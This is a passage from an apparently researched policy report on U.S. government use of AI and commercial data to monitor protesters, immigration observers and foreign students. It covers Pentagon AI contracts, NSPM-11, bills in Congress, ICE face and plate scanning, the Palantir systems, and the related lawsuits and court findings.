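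The reference to intelligence matters for OpenAI because, under its March assurance, the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services. The announcement does not show whether the May agreement changed that. OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI lab, but it is not public whether Google or SpaceX received them. Some of the eight companies may have had less to negotiate, because NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run cloud services that host other companies' models as well.

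In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, warned of the risk of misuse and said that Congress and the public lack information about how the military uses these tools. That lack of information is important because of the scale of use. The Pentagon said more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, in five months. No company could judge the intent behind that many users' requests by reading them one at a time.

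### Should a contract set the limits?

The best argument for "any lawful use" is that a law applies to every supplier and the public can read it. Congress debates laws in the open, and courts can interpret them. OpenAI and the Pentagon, by contrast, rewrote their surveillance terms over a weekend and could do so again without telling anyone. If each of eight suppliers set its own limits, the same request might be allowed on one model and forbidden on another, and executives would be deciding a question that affects the whole country. OpenAI partly accepted this argument, writing that the only good path requires collaboration with "the democratic process".

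The argument depends on the law already settling the question. The law has not settled it for purchased data, because no court has yet tested the agencies' position that they may buy such data without a warrant. Transformer adds that the government has for decades stretched the meaning of "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programs. A supplier that agrees to an "any lawful use" clause accepts the government's interpretations in advance.

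A contract limit can fill the gap quickly, and Congress can still settle the matter either way by statute. It is a poor permanent solution because a protester whose phone appears on a surveillance list is not a party to the contract and probably could not enforce it. Brown welcomed the new language but wrote that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that layers of secrecy would severely hinder outsiders' understanding of what military AI does in war, according to TechRadar.

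### The government's own rules

The executive branch loosened its internal rules on AI in 2026. The companion framework to NSM-25, President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, had barred agencies from using AI to profile, target or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free expression and assembly. It also required risk assessments for AI uses with a high impact on people. Because of the word "solely", an agency could usually avoid the ban by naming a second reason, but the framework addressed the monitoring of protesters more directly than any later rule.

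On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and tells agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff without delay. It bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. This ban adds little where the dispute is over what is lawful. NSPM-11 also refers to rules protecting the privacy of "American citizens", a narrower group than U.S. persons, though it separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution. Like *Executive Order 12333*, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

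The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

NSPM-11 has more force as a rule for suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without government approval. The purpose is reasonable, because a company should not be able to switch off software that a unit is using in combat. But a safety filter that blocks a forbidden request also prevents a use of the system. OpenAI said in February that it kept "full discretion" over its filters, and no public document explains how that discretion is compatible with the NSPM-11 requirement.

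The memorandum also tells the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that agencies will turn the policies into contract requirements. A supplier seeking a stricter surveillance clause would then be negotiating against a presidential instruction as well as Hegseth's order.

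The detailed safeguards were supposed to follow. NSPM-11 gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for classified and other sensitive government systems, 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI. Trump signed a separate policy in June to re-establish the committee, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026).

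It is unclear whether the governance policy was issued. NSPM-11 mentions publishing two other documents, on AI security and testing, but not this one, so agencies could be following a policy the public has not seen. If they have no such policy, the main written limits on military AI surveillance are the general ones in NSPM-11 and the older rules on collecting information about Americans.

### Proposals in Congress

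Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). The bill would ban the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans, to launch nuclear weapons or to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorization. Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill* reports that Slotkin told Pentagon nominees at a hearing that there was "really no law" on the subject and blamed Congress. The Pentagon said it already complied with the limits she wanted.

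Several other Democrats then introduced bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2 bill would also bar the use of AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, who hold senior posts on the Senate's defense committees, introduced another bill on June 8.

The proposals differ in wording that would matter a great deal for purchased data. In *Senate seeks to expand, restrict AI use with Department of Defense*, DeSilver quotes one, apparently the Reed-Coons bill, that would prohibit using AI for "warrantless monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting of individuals or groups" believed to be in the United States. On a plain reading, this would bar an analyst from using AI to track marchers through purchased phone locations without a warrant, and it would protect foreign students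 as well as citizens.

Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that would deny funds for AI used in domestic surveillance that "would require a warrant under the Fourth Amendment" if a police officer did it. The agencies maintain that they need no warrant to buy data, so that test alone might not cover their purchases. The amendment also covered surveillance that would violate the Privacy Act or the Pentagon's privacy directive, which might include some of those purchases.

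The most promising vehicle was the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18 to 9 on June 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Senator Slotkin voted against it because of its cost and the war in Iran. Even so, her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) listed her AI bill among the provisions the committee had included and described it as ensuring that "AI cannot be used to spy on the American people".

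Liang (2026) gives a more cautious account in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee's AI language largely follows the Reed-Coons bill, which is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Most of it concerns autonomous weapons, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The two accounts are compatible if the committee adopted the idea of Slotkin's ban in looser words. Republicans on the committee accepted the AI provisions into the bill's basic text, so some kind of limit had support from both parties.

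In its version, the House Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to update its own directive on autonomous systems and military AI, but left it more discretion over the contents than the Senate draft did. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compared the two drafts in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* and preferred the Senate's. The group also cited its own poll, in which voters expressed strong concern about government surveillance with AI.

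The House passed its bill in July (Campbell, 2026, *GOP Rep. Called Israeli–U.S. Defense Tech Integration "Dangerous"*). In mid-October the Senate still had only a committee draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to reconcile a House bill that deferred to the Pentagon with a Senate draft that set some limits in law.

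The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the annual defense bill on December 8, when both chambers still had to pass it, according to Smith (2026) in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has no section heading that mentions a limit on surveillance under research and development, a natural place for AI rules. The only heading there that names artificial intelligence is for a pilot program on data security for AI systems. The Senate committee's surveillance language could still be in another part of the bill, which also contains the year's intelligence authorization act, so whether it survived is unconfirmed.

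## Immigration agencies and the people who protest or film them

Civilian agencies account for most of the documented use of commercial software to monitor American protesters. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), both part of the Department of Homeland Security, have scanned the faces and license plates of people who protest against their operations or film them. Videos, officials' accounts and the department's statements support this. There is much less evidence that the agencies have used other tools they bought, such as phone-location search and AI that monitors social media, on protesters.

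Many people in these cases call themselves observers. They stand near immigration agents or follow them by car, and record what happens. Most federal appeals courts recognize a First Amendment right to record police in public. That right does not cover obstructing an arrest, and the agencies and the observers disagree about when observing becomes obstruction.

### Los Angeles, Chicago and Minneapolis

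In June 2025, while Guard soldiers and Marines were deploying to Los Angeles, Homeland Security flew its own MQ-9 Predator drones over protests against immigration raids. The drones carry infrared and high-definition cameras and can track scores of people within 15 nautical miles, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in the privacy group EPIC's lawsuit against the department. Homeland Security posted some of the footage on X. The flights show that the department watched crowds, but not that it identified the people in them.

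The department sent a large force to Chicago that September. Agents there used their phones to scan residents' faces, and ICE later posted drone footage of protesters on Facebook. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued, alleging that the department had used face recognition in the field more than 100,000 times. Agents also scan people whose immigration status they want to check, so that figure is not a count of protesters. Marimar Martinez, whom a Border Patrol agent shot five times, has said that agents circulated her photograph and social media account days before the shooting.

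The largest operation began in Minneapolis and St. Paul in December 2025, with about 2,000 agents. In January 2026 federal agents shot and killed two U.S. citizens there, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, and residents organized to follow agents' cars. That month a Homeland Security official sent a memo telling some agents on temporary duty in Minneapolis to "capture all images, license plates, identifications, and general information" on protesters, "agitators" and others, and to record it all on one form. CNN reported the memo after reviewing internal correspondence, but other news organizations have not confirmed it. Accounts from observers in the city are consistent with the memo's instructions.

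A smaller operation in Portland, Maine, in late January produced the most detailed court record of the monitoring.

### Face recognition on agents' phones

Observers allege that ICE and CBP agents began using an app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). By their account, an agent photographs a face with a phone, and the app compares the picture with about 200 million images in government databases to identify the person. They allege that the app also sends the photo and the location to CBP's Automated Targeting System, which keeps them for 15 years. Homeland Security has named the Japanese company NEC as the supplier of the app's technology.

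ICE also uses Clearview AI, which compares a photo with billions of pictures copied from social media and other websites and returns the pages where similar faces appear. The department had said that it used Clearview to investigate child exploitation, and its $3.75 million contract of September 2025 added investigations of attacks on law enforcement officers. Clearview calls its product "an after-the-fact research tool", according to RSN's *The Powerful Tools in ICE's Arsenal to Track Suspects — and Protesters*. The Air Force has also paid Clearview for a small research project on face-recognition glasses.

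The New York Times' *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are* (2026) reported that ICE agents told at least seven U.S. citizens around Minneapolis in January that they were being recorded with face recognition. The Times verified videos of such encounters and reviewed two photographs of agents scanning protesters' faces with Mobile Fortify. Three current and former department officials told the newspaper that the agencies were using their new technology to track both immigrants and citizens who protested.

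In June 2026 the secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that his department had used face recognition on people outside Delaney Hall, an immigration detention center in New Jersey. He defended it as a response to attacks on officers. Some protests there had turned into intense clashes, and police and agents had arrested dozens of people. His testimony confirmed that the department uses the technology at protests, but it did not establish whether agents scan only people they suspect of a crime.

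A 2023 directive barred the department from using face recognition to monitor people indiscriminately or to target them solely for exercising their constitutional rights. EPIC says the department rescinded the directive in February 2025, about three months before Mobile Fortify came into use. The department told the Maine court that another policy still forbids profiling people for First Amendment activity.

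### License plates

An agent who knows someone's name may have learned it without face recognition. On January 10, 2026, Nicole Cleland, a 56-year-old volunteer, was following an agent's car through Richfield, Minnesota. The agent stopped, walked over, addressed her as Nicole and said he had face recognition. But she was driving her own car, and an agent can get the registered owner's name from a license plate in seconds.

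In Minnesota and Maine, immigration agents drove to the homes of observers who were following them, a tactic that Minnesotans came to call being "driven home by ICE". In Reuters' *ICE is cracking down on people who follow them in their cars* (2026), one ICE officer said that officers had run the plates of people following them and led them home "to freak them out". Reuters also verified a video of an officer leading a woman back to her house north of St. Paul. A plate lookup in state records would be enough to do this without any AI, and is the simpler explanation in many cases.

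Commercial data lets agents learn more from a license plate. In November 2025, ICE adopted an app called Mobile Companion. An agent who scans a plate with it can see where cameras have recorded the car and what data brokers hold on its owner, including addresses, associates and social media activity. ICE bought a $5 million subscription to Thomson Reuters' plate data in May 2025, according to Michigan Public's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026). The agencies also get data from police camera networks.

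Michael Khalili, who followed immigration agents around Minneapolis as an observer, asked the state for records of how often law enforcement had looked him up. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) reported that officers had looked him up twice before he started observing and 55 times from March to August 2026. The figures cover all law enforcement, so some of the searches may have come from local police.

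### Phone-location search

Phone-location tools use the same advertising data as the weather-app example. ICE buys access through Penlink, a Nebraska company. According to material about Penlink's Webloc tool obtained by the technology site 404 Media, the user draws a shape on a map and picks a time. The software then lists the device codes of the phones that were inside the shape and shows where each one traveled. The user still has to find out who owns the phones.

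Homeland Security began buying phone-location data years before the current operations. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had used such data without following privacy rules. CBP also bought Locate X, the tool that Special Operations Command licensed for missions overseas. In January 2026 ICE asked companies what "big data" and advertising technology they could offer, and whether users could search the data by name, phone, device or location.

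Procurement records show that ICE bought Penlink's products, and 404 Media's documents show what Webloc can do, but neither shows agents using Webloc to list the phones at a protest. *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026), a student policy brief from the University of Michigan, states that ICE locates protesters' phones without a warrant. The brief relies on news reports for this, and the *Times* article it cites doesn't attribute any specific phone search to ICE. Tech Policy Press' *How ICE Will Spy on Protesters* describes a capability when it calls location tracking one of the most powerful tools the department can use on observers.

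The most intrusive product ICE has bought is software from Paragon, an Israeli company, that can break into a phone and read its messages, including those in encrypted apps. When Democrats in Congress asked about spyware, the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged in April 2026 that it used a "specific tool" but did not provide the documents on safeguards that they had requested. Nobody has published evidence that ICE hacked a protester's phone.

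### Social media monitoring

In September 2025 ICE signed a five-year, $5.7 million contract for software from Zignal Labs, a California company. The Lever, an investigative news outlet, found the purchase in federal procurement records. ICE bought the licenses through a reseller to provide its criminal investigations branch with "real-time data analysis". The Secret Service had used the product since 2019, and the Pentagon has also been a customer.

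According to Zignal's marketing, the software takes in more than eight billion social media posts a day, in over 100 languages. It uses machine learning to sort them by subject and image recognition to pick out text and emblems in pictures and videos. Customers receive "curated detection feeds" of posts that match what they have told the software to look for. A feed could track threats against a named officer, or everyone who posts that ICE is on a certain street.

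The contract shows that ICE can use Zignal, but no document, witness account or court filing made public so far shows an agent using it to monitor protesters. Penlink also sells ICE a tool that combines social media posts with data from brokers to build a file on anyone with an account. The *Times* reported that, according to officials, the department was using such tools in Minneapolis, but it did not describe any particular person's file.

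In June 2026 an ICE officer confronted a poll worker in New York over a post she had written about the officer who shot Renee Good. In California, federal officials used an administrative subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, to try to identify the owner of an Instagram account that tracked ICE activity. Neither case shows how officers found the posts, and someone could have reported them. In the California case, officials still needed a subpoena to try to learn the owner's name, which suggests a limit to the monitoring software.

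### Palantir's data platforms

Palantir's products mainly connect records that an agency already has or buys elsewhere. ICE uses at least three of these products. The oldest is Investigative Case Management (ICM), and ICE's criminal investigators have kept their case files in it since the mid-2010s. Agents enter people, cars and addresses, and the software links them to other cases and databases.

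The second is a system for finding and tracking people to deport. Palantir has been building it with AI under a contract worth nearly $30 million that ICE awarded in April 2025, and two Homeland Security officials told the *Times* that the agency had begun using it. The third is an app called ELITE. According to an ICE user guide that 404 Media obtained, it shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely the address is to be current. The app uses data from other agencies, such as the home addresses of Medicaid patients who lack legal status.

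The military is also a major Palantir customer. It uses the company's Maven system, and in 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion. Palantir's tools for combining records therefore serve both military operations and immigration enforcement, though this does not mean the Pentagon and ICE share data.

A person familiar with Palantir told the *Times* that the company's database for ICE helps agents identify only noncitizens. ICM has a wider scope because criminal investigators can open a file on anyone. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) traced how ICE's records on a person can reach the CBP officers who screen travelers. Those records come from the Maine lawsuit, which offers the strongest evidence that a Palantir product holds information on an observer. In that case, ICM was used for ordinary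 record-keeping, since a human agent chose whom to enter.

### Is there a database of protesters?

On January 23, 2026, Colleen Fagan was filming immigration agents in a South Portland, Maine, parking lot when one of them recorded her license plate. When she asked why, the agent replied, "Cause we have a nice little database", and said she was now considered a domestic terrorist. Two days earlier, agents in another parking lot had told Elinor Hilton that she was going on a "domestic terrorist watchlist". Both women recorded the exchanges, and the government has not disputed the agents' words.

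Two ICE officials, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that ICE had tracked protesters for several months in an internal database. They said it contained names, photos, locations, license plates and the actions that had aroused suspicion, and was meant to spot patterns that could lead to criminal charges.

Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, told Congress in February 2026 that there was "no database for protesters". The Department of Homeland Security has also repeatedly said that it runs no database of "domestic terrorists", though it monitors and refers "all threats, assaults and obstruction" of its officers.

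Lyons gave a longer answer in an April 21 letter to members of Congress, which NPR's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026) first made public. He again denied that ICE had a database of citizens protesting against it, but acknowledged that it had gathered information at protests involving alleged crimes. He wrote that ICE did this to identify people it reasonably suspected of breaking federal law or of "directly supporting" others who did, and to deal with safety concerns. If agents did not arrest a person, he wrote, the information became "an official government record". He denied only that the department kept a "separate, standalone database" of such people.

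The denials and the agents' statements can therefore both be accurate. ICE may have no list labeled "protesters" while keeping records on protesters in the systems it uses for everyone else. Scarlet Kim, an ACLU lawyer who represents observers in Memphis and Minneapolis, reads the letter this way. A Senate report took a similar view and found evidence that agents had photographed protesters and "compiled intelligence reports about them", according to MeriTalk's *Senate report questions ICE data collection practices*. Protesters are affected if an officer who later searches their name sees the record, whatever the department calls the system.

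In January 2026 the journalist Ken Klippenstein, citing two senior officials, reported that Homeland Security and the FBI kept secret watchlists of anti-ICE and pro-Palestinian protesters under code names such as Bluekey and Sparta. NPR could not confirm the report, and it remains unproven. Lyons wrote that ICE did not maintain, add to or use such programs, but he did not answer for the rest of Homeland Security, which the lawmakers had also asked about.

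### Lost travel privileges

Several observers have lost their membership of Global Entry, CBP's program for faster airport screening, after encounters with immigration agents. Cleland, a member since 2014, received an email revoking hers three days after the agent addressed her by name. Khalili's membership ended the day after ICE officers stopped and photographed him. The notices gave no reason, and CBP restored Khalili's membership after a HuffPost reporter asked about it.

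EPIC argues in its complaint that the Automated Targeting System explains this. The system holds traveler records and photos from Mobile Fortify, and agents can add "derogatory" entries about people they find suspicious. CBP continuously searches it for such information on Global Entry members, even when they have no travel planned. A derogatory entry made by an agent on a Minneapolis street could therefore end someone's membership within days.

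Each part of that process exists, according to the department's own privacy documents, and the timing in these cases is hard to explain as coincidence. The evidence is still circumstantial, because CBP can also revoke membership if someone is under investigation, and nobody has published the entry that led to Cleland's or Khalili's revocation.

### Threats to agents and the meaning of interference

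Homeland Security justifies its monitoring by citing danger. Officers have been assaulted, and identifying someone filmed attacking an officer is normal police work. The department says that following agents' cars endangers everyone involved. It said that people following officers by car in February 2026 had made hand motions suggesting they had a gun. Reuters could not verify this, and noted that many of the department's statements after violent encounters had been inaccurate or incomplete.

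The justification depends on what counts as interference. People are usually charged under a federal law against "forcibly" assaulting, resisting, impeding or interfering with an officer. Reuters counted at least 655 prosecutions under it from the summer of 2025 to February 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, although not all concerned immigration agents. One of the people arrested was Becky Ringstrom, a mother of seven. She said she had stayed several car lengths behind agents in suburban Minneapolis, while the department said she had "stalked law enforcement". Seth Stoughton, a law professor who studies policing, doubted that following a car without physical contact could be forcible.

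Senior officials have used a much wider definition. Kristi Noem, Mullin's predecessor, described videotaping agents during operations as violence. If filming counts as a threat to officers, nearly every observer is in the group Lyons said ICE may keep records on. The Privacy Act's law enforcement exception would then leave observers little protection.

In January 2026, a federal judge in Minneapolis ruled that following ICE at an appropriate distance did not justify a stop or an arrest, but an appeals court suspended the order ten days later. In June, prosecutors charged 15 Minnesota activists with conspiring to impede or injure an officer, after an investigation based on NSPM-7, the presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism.

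### The Maine lawsuit

Fagan and Hilton sued Homeland Security on February 23, 2026, with lawyers from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group. They claim that the agencies collected and kept their information in retaliation for protected speech, and that agents threatened them to stop them from observing. They asked for an immediate order barring both practices.

The government called the agents' remarks "empty threats" that broke department policy. ICE searched its databases and reported that neither woman was in them. Government lawyers also argued that the women lacked standing to seek protection against future conduct because they could not show that they would probably meet such agents again.

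Judge John Woodcock refused the order on March 23, finding that the women had not yet shown that a database existed. He noted that the government had said the two women were not in a database but had avoided saying that none existed. He also wrote that he was not condoning the agents' conduct in the videos and that the case raised serious constitutional issues. The two sides then conducted limited discovery, a stage the activists in *Laird* never reached.

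In April a couple, Xenia Pantos and Carly Williams, also joined the case. In January Pantos had been driving Williams's car to work in Portland and stopped for a few minutes to watch agents. Hours later a man who said he was from Homeland Security called Williams. Williams told NPR that the caller said people doing "that type of thing" were going on a domestic terrorist watchlist.

In March the couple drove home from Quebec City in Pantos's car, and a CBP officer took them aside for about an hour. Early on, the officer asked whether Williams had the registration for her own car, which they were not driving. The couple concluded that the officer was reading from a record made after the January incident.

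Discovery supported the plaintiffs. According to Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), the agent who made the call had classified Williams in an investigative database under a label that is blacked out in the public copy. She has records in both ICM and TECS, a system that CBP officers consult at the border. Williams owns the car, but Pantos was the one who had stopped to watch. The agent had also tried and failed to create a record for Hilton, and had labeled other observers for being "professional protestors".

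The filing also contains evidence against the government's claim that a few agents had acted against policy. When one team reported that it was taking observers to their homes, the operation's command center replied, "Take em home". The department's designated witness testified that agents who did this were acting within their authority, and that threatening someone with a terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique.

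One side selected this evidence, and much of the material is still secret. But the quotations come from internal messages and sworn testimony, which makes them stronger evidence than the earlier anonymous accounts. Discovery covered the agents of only two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine, so it can't show how common such records are.

The plaintiffs want the court to order Williams's records archived and her label removed, and to ban the threats and the visits to observers' homes. They also want to bar the government from acting against them based on information it collected because of their observing. The government has asked the judge to dismiss the case. Protect Democracy filed its last brief on the injunction on October 16, and its case page, *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), lists no ruling. On October 23 a local newspaper asked the judge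 to open the sealed records, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026).

### Nationwide lawsuits

EPIC sued in San Diego in July 2026 with Cleland and two other observers. It claims that Homeland Security adopted a secret policy of recording people who watch or protest against its agents. No document setting out such a policy is public, and EPIC infers it from the Minneapolis memo, the Lyons letter and similar incidents in several states. EPIC mainly argues that the Privacy Act forbids these records, and that the department should at least have announced them and invited comments. The public notice for the Automated Targeting System describes a tool for screening travelers and cargo and does not mention people filming arrests.

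Common Cause, a nonprofit that promotes political participation, brought a broader case in Washington, D.C., on September 10, with Khalili as a plaintiff. The suit names the Justice Department and the FBI as well as Homeland Security. The complaint describes encounters between federal officers and seven Common Cause members in Maryland, Minnesota and New Jersey. According to the complaint, ICE officers in Maryland told one member that they had identified the member by face recognition. Common Cause argues that the incidents result from national policy, including NSPM-7, and seeks a nationwide ban on intimidating or retaliating against observers. Homeland Security and the Justice Department did not immediately respond to questions about the suit, and the FBI declined to comment.

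Both cases were months old in December 2026. Their plaintiffs are better placed to show standing than the activists in *Laird*, because Cleland and Khalili each lost a government benefit on a known date. They still have to prove that observing agents was the reason, and the evidence is in the government's files.

In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a separate case, brought by the ACLU of Minnesota, over agents' use of force against protesters and observers (O'Neal, 2026, *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed*). That case was about pepper spray and chemical munitions, so the dismissal did not settle whether the agencies may keep records on observers.

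### Requests for records and action in Congress

Several organizations are trying to obtain the government's documents. The Intercept (2026) sued Homeland Security in New York on June 24 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. The department had acknowledged its requests for documents on the surveillance of protesters and on travel restrictions but produced nothing. The Intercept cites an agent's recorded remark, an exhibit in a Minnesota case, that an observer would have "a hard time traveling from now on". The free-speech group FIRE had sued over similar records in May. The ACLU and the MacArthur Justice Center want documents on retaliation against people who film agents, according to Law360's *ACLU Demands DHS Info On Filming Feds' Retaliation Policies*. These suits can force the government to disclose documents but not to stop the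 monitoring.

Democrats in Congress have responded mostly by writing letters. In a February 2026 letter, Senator Ed Markey asked whether the department kept any record of protesters who had not been accused of a crime (Senator Markey's office, 2026). ICE replied that it does not approve additions to the government's terrorist screening list, which did not answer his question. Representative Maxwell Frost received the Lyons letter. Markey and Frost then wrote jointly that ICE's "shifting and carefully worded responses" kept Congress from learning the extent of the surveillance. In April, House members asked about Palantir's contracts in a separate letter (Representative Goldman's office, 2026).

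Frost also introduced a bill that would let people sue federal agents who retaliate against them for filming (Representative Frost's office, 2026). A bill from Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, would limit the use of Mobile Fortify. Thompson's bill had not moved past its introduction by June 2026. Either bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress takes office in January 2027.

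## State Department screening of social media posts

In early 2025 the State Department set out to revoke foreign students' visas over pro-Palestinian activism, under a program officials called "Catch and Revoke". Officials told a reporter that AI would help search the students' social media accounts. According to later sworn testimony, Homeland Security analysts worked through names from activist websites, but AI's role is still unclear. Two federal judges have held that the government violated the First Amendment, and a third has let a challenge to the online monitoring go ahead.

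### What officials said AI would do

Axios published the first account, *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*, on March 6, 2025. Unnamed senior officials said the department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for sympathy with Hamas after its attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. The United States lists Hamas as a terrorist organization, and a student could lose a visa over a post that seemed to endorse the attack.

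Officials were also checking news reports of demonstrations and lawsuits by Jewish students. They had already searched the records of 100,000 people in the student visa database for anyone who had lost a visa after an arrest or suspension, and said they found no such cases from the Biden administration. That search compares government records, so it does not require AI.

The officials did not name a product or give an error rate. The State Department did not comment directly on the report, according to KSL's *State Department to reportedly use AI to revoke visas of students*.

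The department's written orders are better documented. A cable of February 28 told consular officers to monitor visa holders inside and outside the country and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. A second cable, on March 25, required them to screen the social media of visa applicants and visa holders. Its grounds for refusal included hostility toward American citizens, culture and government as well as terrorism, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS directive instructs consular officers to review all visa applicants' social media*.

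### Where the names came from

The sworn evidence comes from *AAUP v. Rubio*, a suit by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association. The judge in Boston set out this evidence in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025).

Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office of ICE's criminal investigations branch, testified that his superiors told him in early March to look at campus protesters. He had never received such a request since taking the job in 2019. They directed him to Canary Mission, a website he had not heard of that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The site listed more than 5,000 people, so his office formed a "tiger team" with analysts from its counterterrorism, cyber and trade units. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, and others came from the website of Betar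 U.S., a Zionist activist group, and from lists that department leaders passed down.

The analysts searched public and government sources and wrote reports on fewer than 5 percent of the people. Another ICE office could then send a report to the State Department with a letter. John Armstrong, the senior consular official there, could revoke a student's visa himself. Deporting a permanent resident on foreign policy grounds required a personal decision by Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

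Hatch said analysts looked for violence, obstruction and support for terrorism, but nobody had defined "supporting terrorist organizations". They collected possible signs of this, such as statements backing a terrorist leader, and left the judgment to others. Armstrong relied entirely on ICE's reports and letters when he recommended deporting three of the students, so a website's accusation could reach Rubio without anyone checking it independently. Armstrong had received no guidance on what counts as antisemitism, and he testified that people who say they oppose only Israel are using "a dodge". The State Department's website says that criticism of Israel like that leveled at any other country is not antisemitic.

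Young's account of this process does not mention AI. The account mainly covers Homeland Security, which may have run its searches separately from the State Department, so it does not disprove what the State Department officials told Axios. But as far as the trial record shows, none of the five cases examined began with an AI search.

According to Armstrong, the Defense Department took part in March 2025 meetings of the White House's Homeland Security Council where student visas were discussed. The judge did not find that the military had a role in choosing the students.

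### The five students

The trial examined the cases of five people. Mahmoud Khalil, Yunseo Chung and Mohsen Mahdawi had protested at Columbia University or its affiliate Barnard College, Badar Khan Suri was a researcher at Georgetown University, and Rümeysa Öztürk was a graduate student at Tufts University. Agents arrested all of them except Chung, who got a court order first. Federal judges had released the other four by late June 2025.

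The evidence against Öztürk was especially thin. ICE's report attached a Canary Mission page and an opinion article she had co-written, which urged Tufts to sell its investments in companies tied to Israel. A State Department memo noted that Homeland Security had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity or public support for terrorism, but that Armstrong could still revoke her visa at his discretion. He did so the same day. He testified that he had based the decision on her actions, not her words, and cited her protest against Tufts' ties to Israel and her associations. Young accepted that he was sincere but found that he had misunderstood the First Amendment, which also protects expressive acts.

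Armstrong had doubts about some of the other cases. He warned Rubio that he knew of no earlier use of the foreign policy provision, and that courts might scrutinize its use against Khalil and Chung. The government later identified four uses before 2025, all in the 1990s and none over speech inside the United States.

Neither these cases nor the reported totals show how many students lost visas because of something they posted. On March 27, 2025, Rubio said the department might have revoked more than 300 visas. Later reports put the number of students who lost visas that spring at between 1,800 and 4,000, but many of them said they had never protested. Rubio said in April that most of the cancellations came from Homeland Security checks for offenses such as drunk driving.

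### Amnesty's findings on the software

In August 2025 the human rights group Amnesty International tried to identify the technology involved. Its *Tech Made by Palantir and Babel Street Pose Surveillance Threats* (2025) drew on Homeland Security contracts, procurement and privacy documents, and records that other groups had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

One of the two products was Babel X, from the contractor Babel Street, which also sold the Locate X phone-tracking tool. CBP has used Babel X since at least 2019. Given a name, email address or phone number, it can gather a person's social media posts, internet addresses, job history and advertising IDs. It rates the sentiment and likely intent of posts and can keep monitoring for new material after the first search. CBP publicly lists it among its AI projects as a tool for compiling information on travelers who may need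 more screening.

The other product was ImmigrationOS, Palantir's deportation-tracking system for ICE.

Amnesty concluded that there was a "high risk" of the government using these tools for Catch and Revoke. In the same release, it also made the stronger claim that they "play a key role" in identifying people whose visas the government might revoke. The documents Amnesty described support only the first claim. They show that CBP and ICE have the products and what the products can do, but not that the State Department ran students' accounts through them.

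Babel Street did not reply to Amnesty. Palantir replied that its product did not power Catch and Revoke, which it called a State Department initiative. It also said that its work for ICE did not specifically target student protesters, but confirmed that ImmigrationOS helps ICE's deportation branch decide whom to pursue. In 2020, Palantir had told Amnesty that it had declined to work for that branch, partly out of concern about human rights violations.

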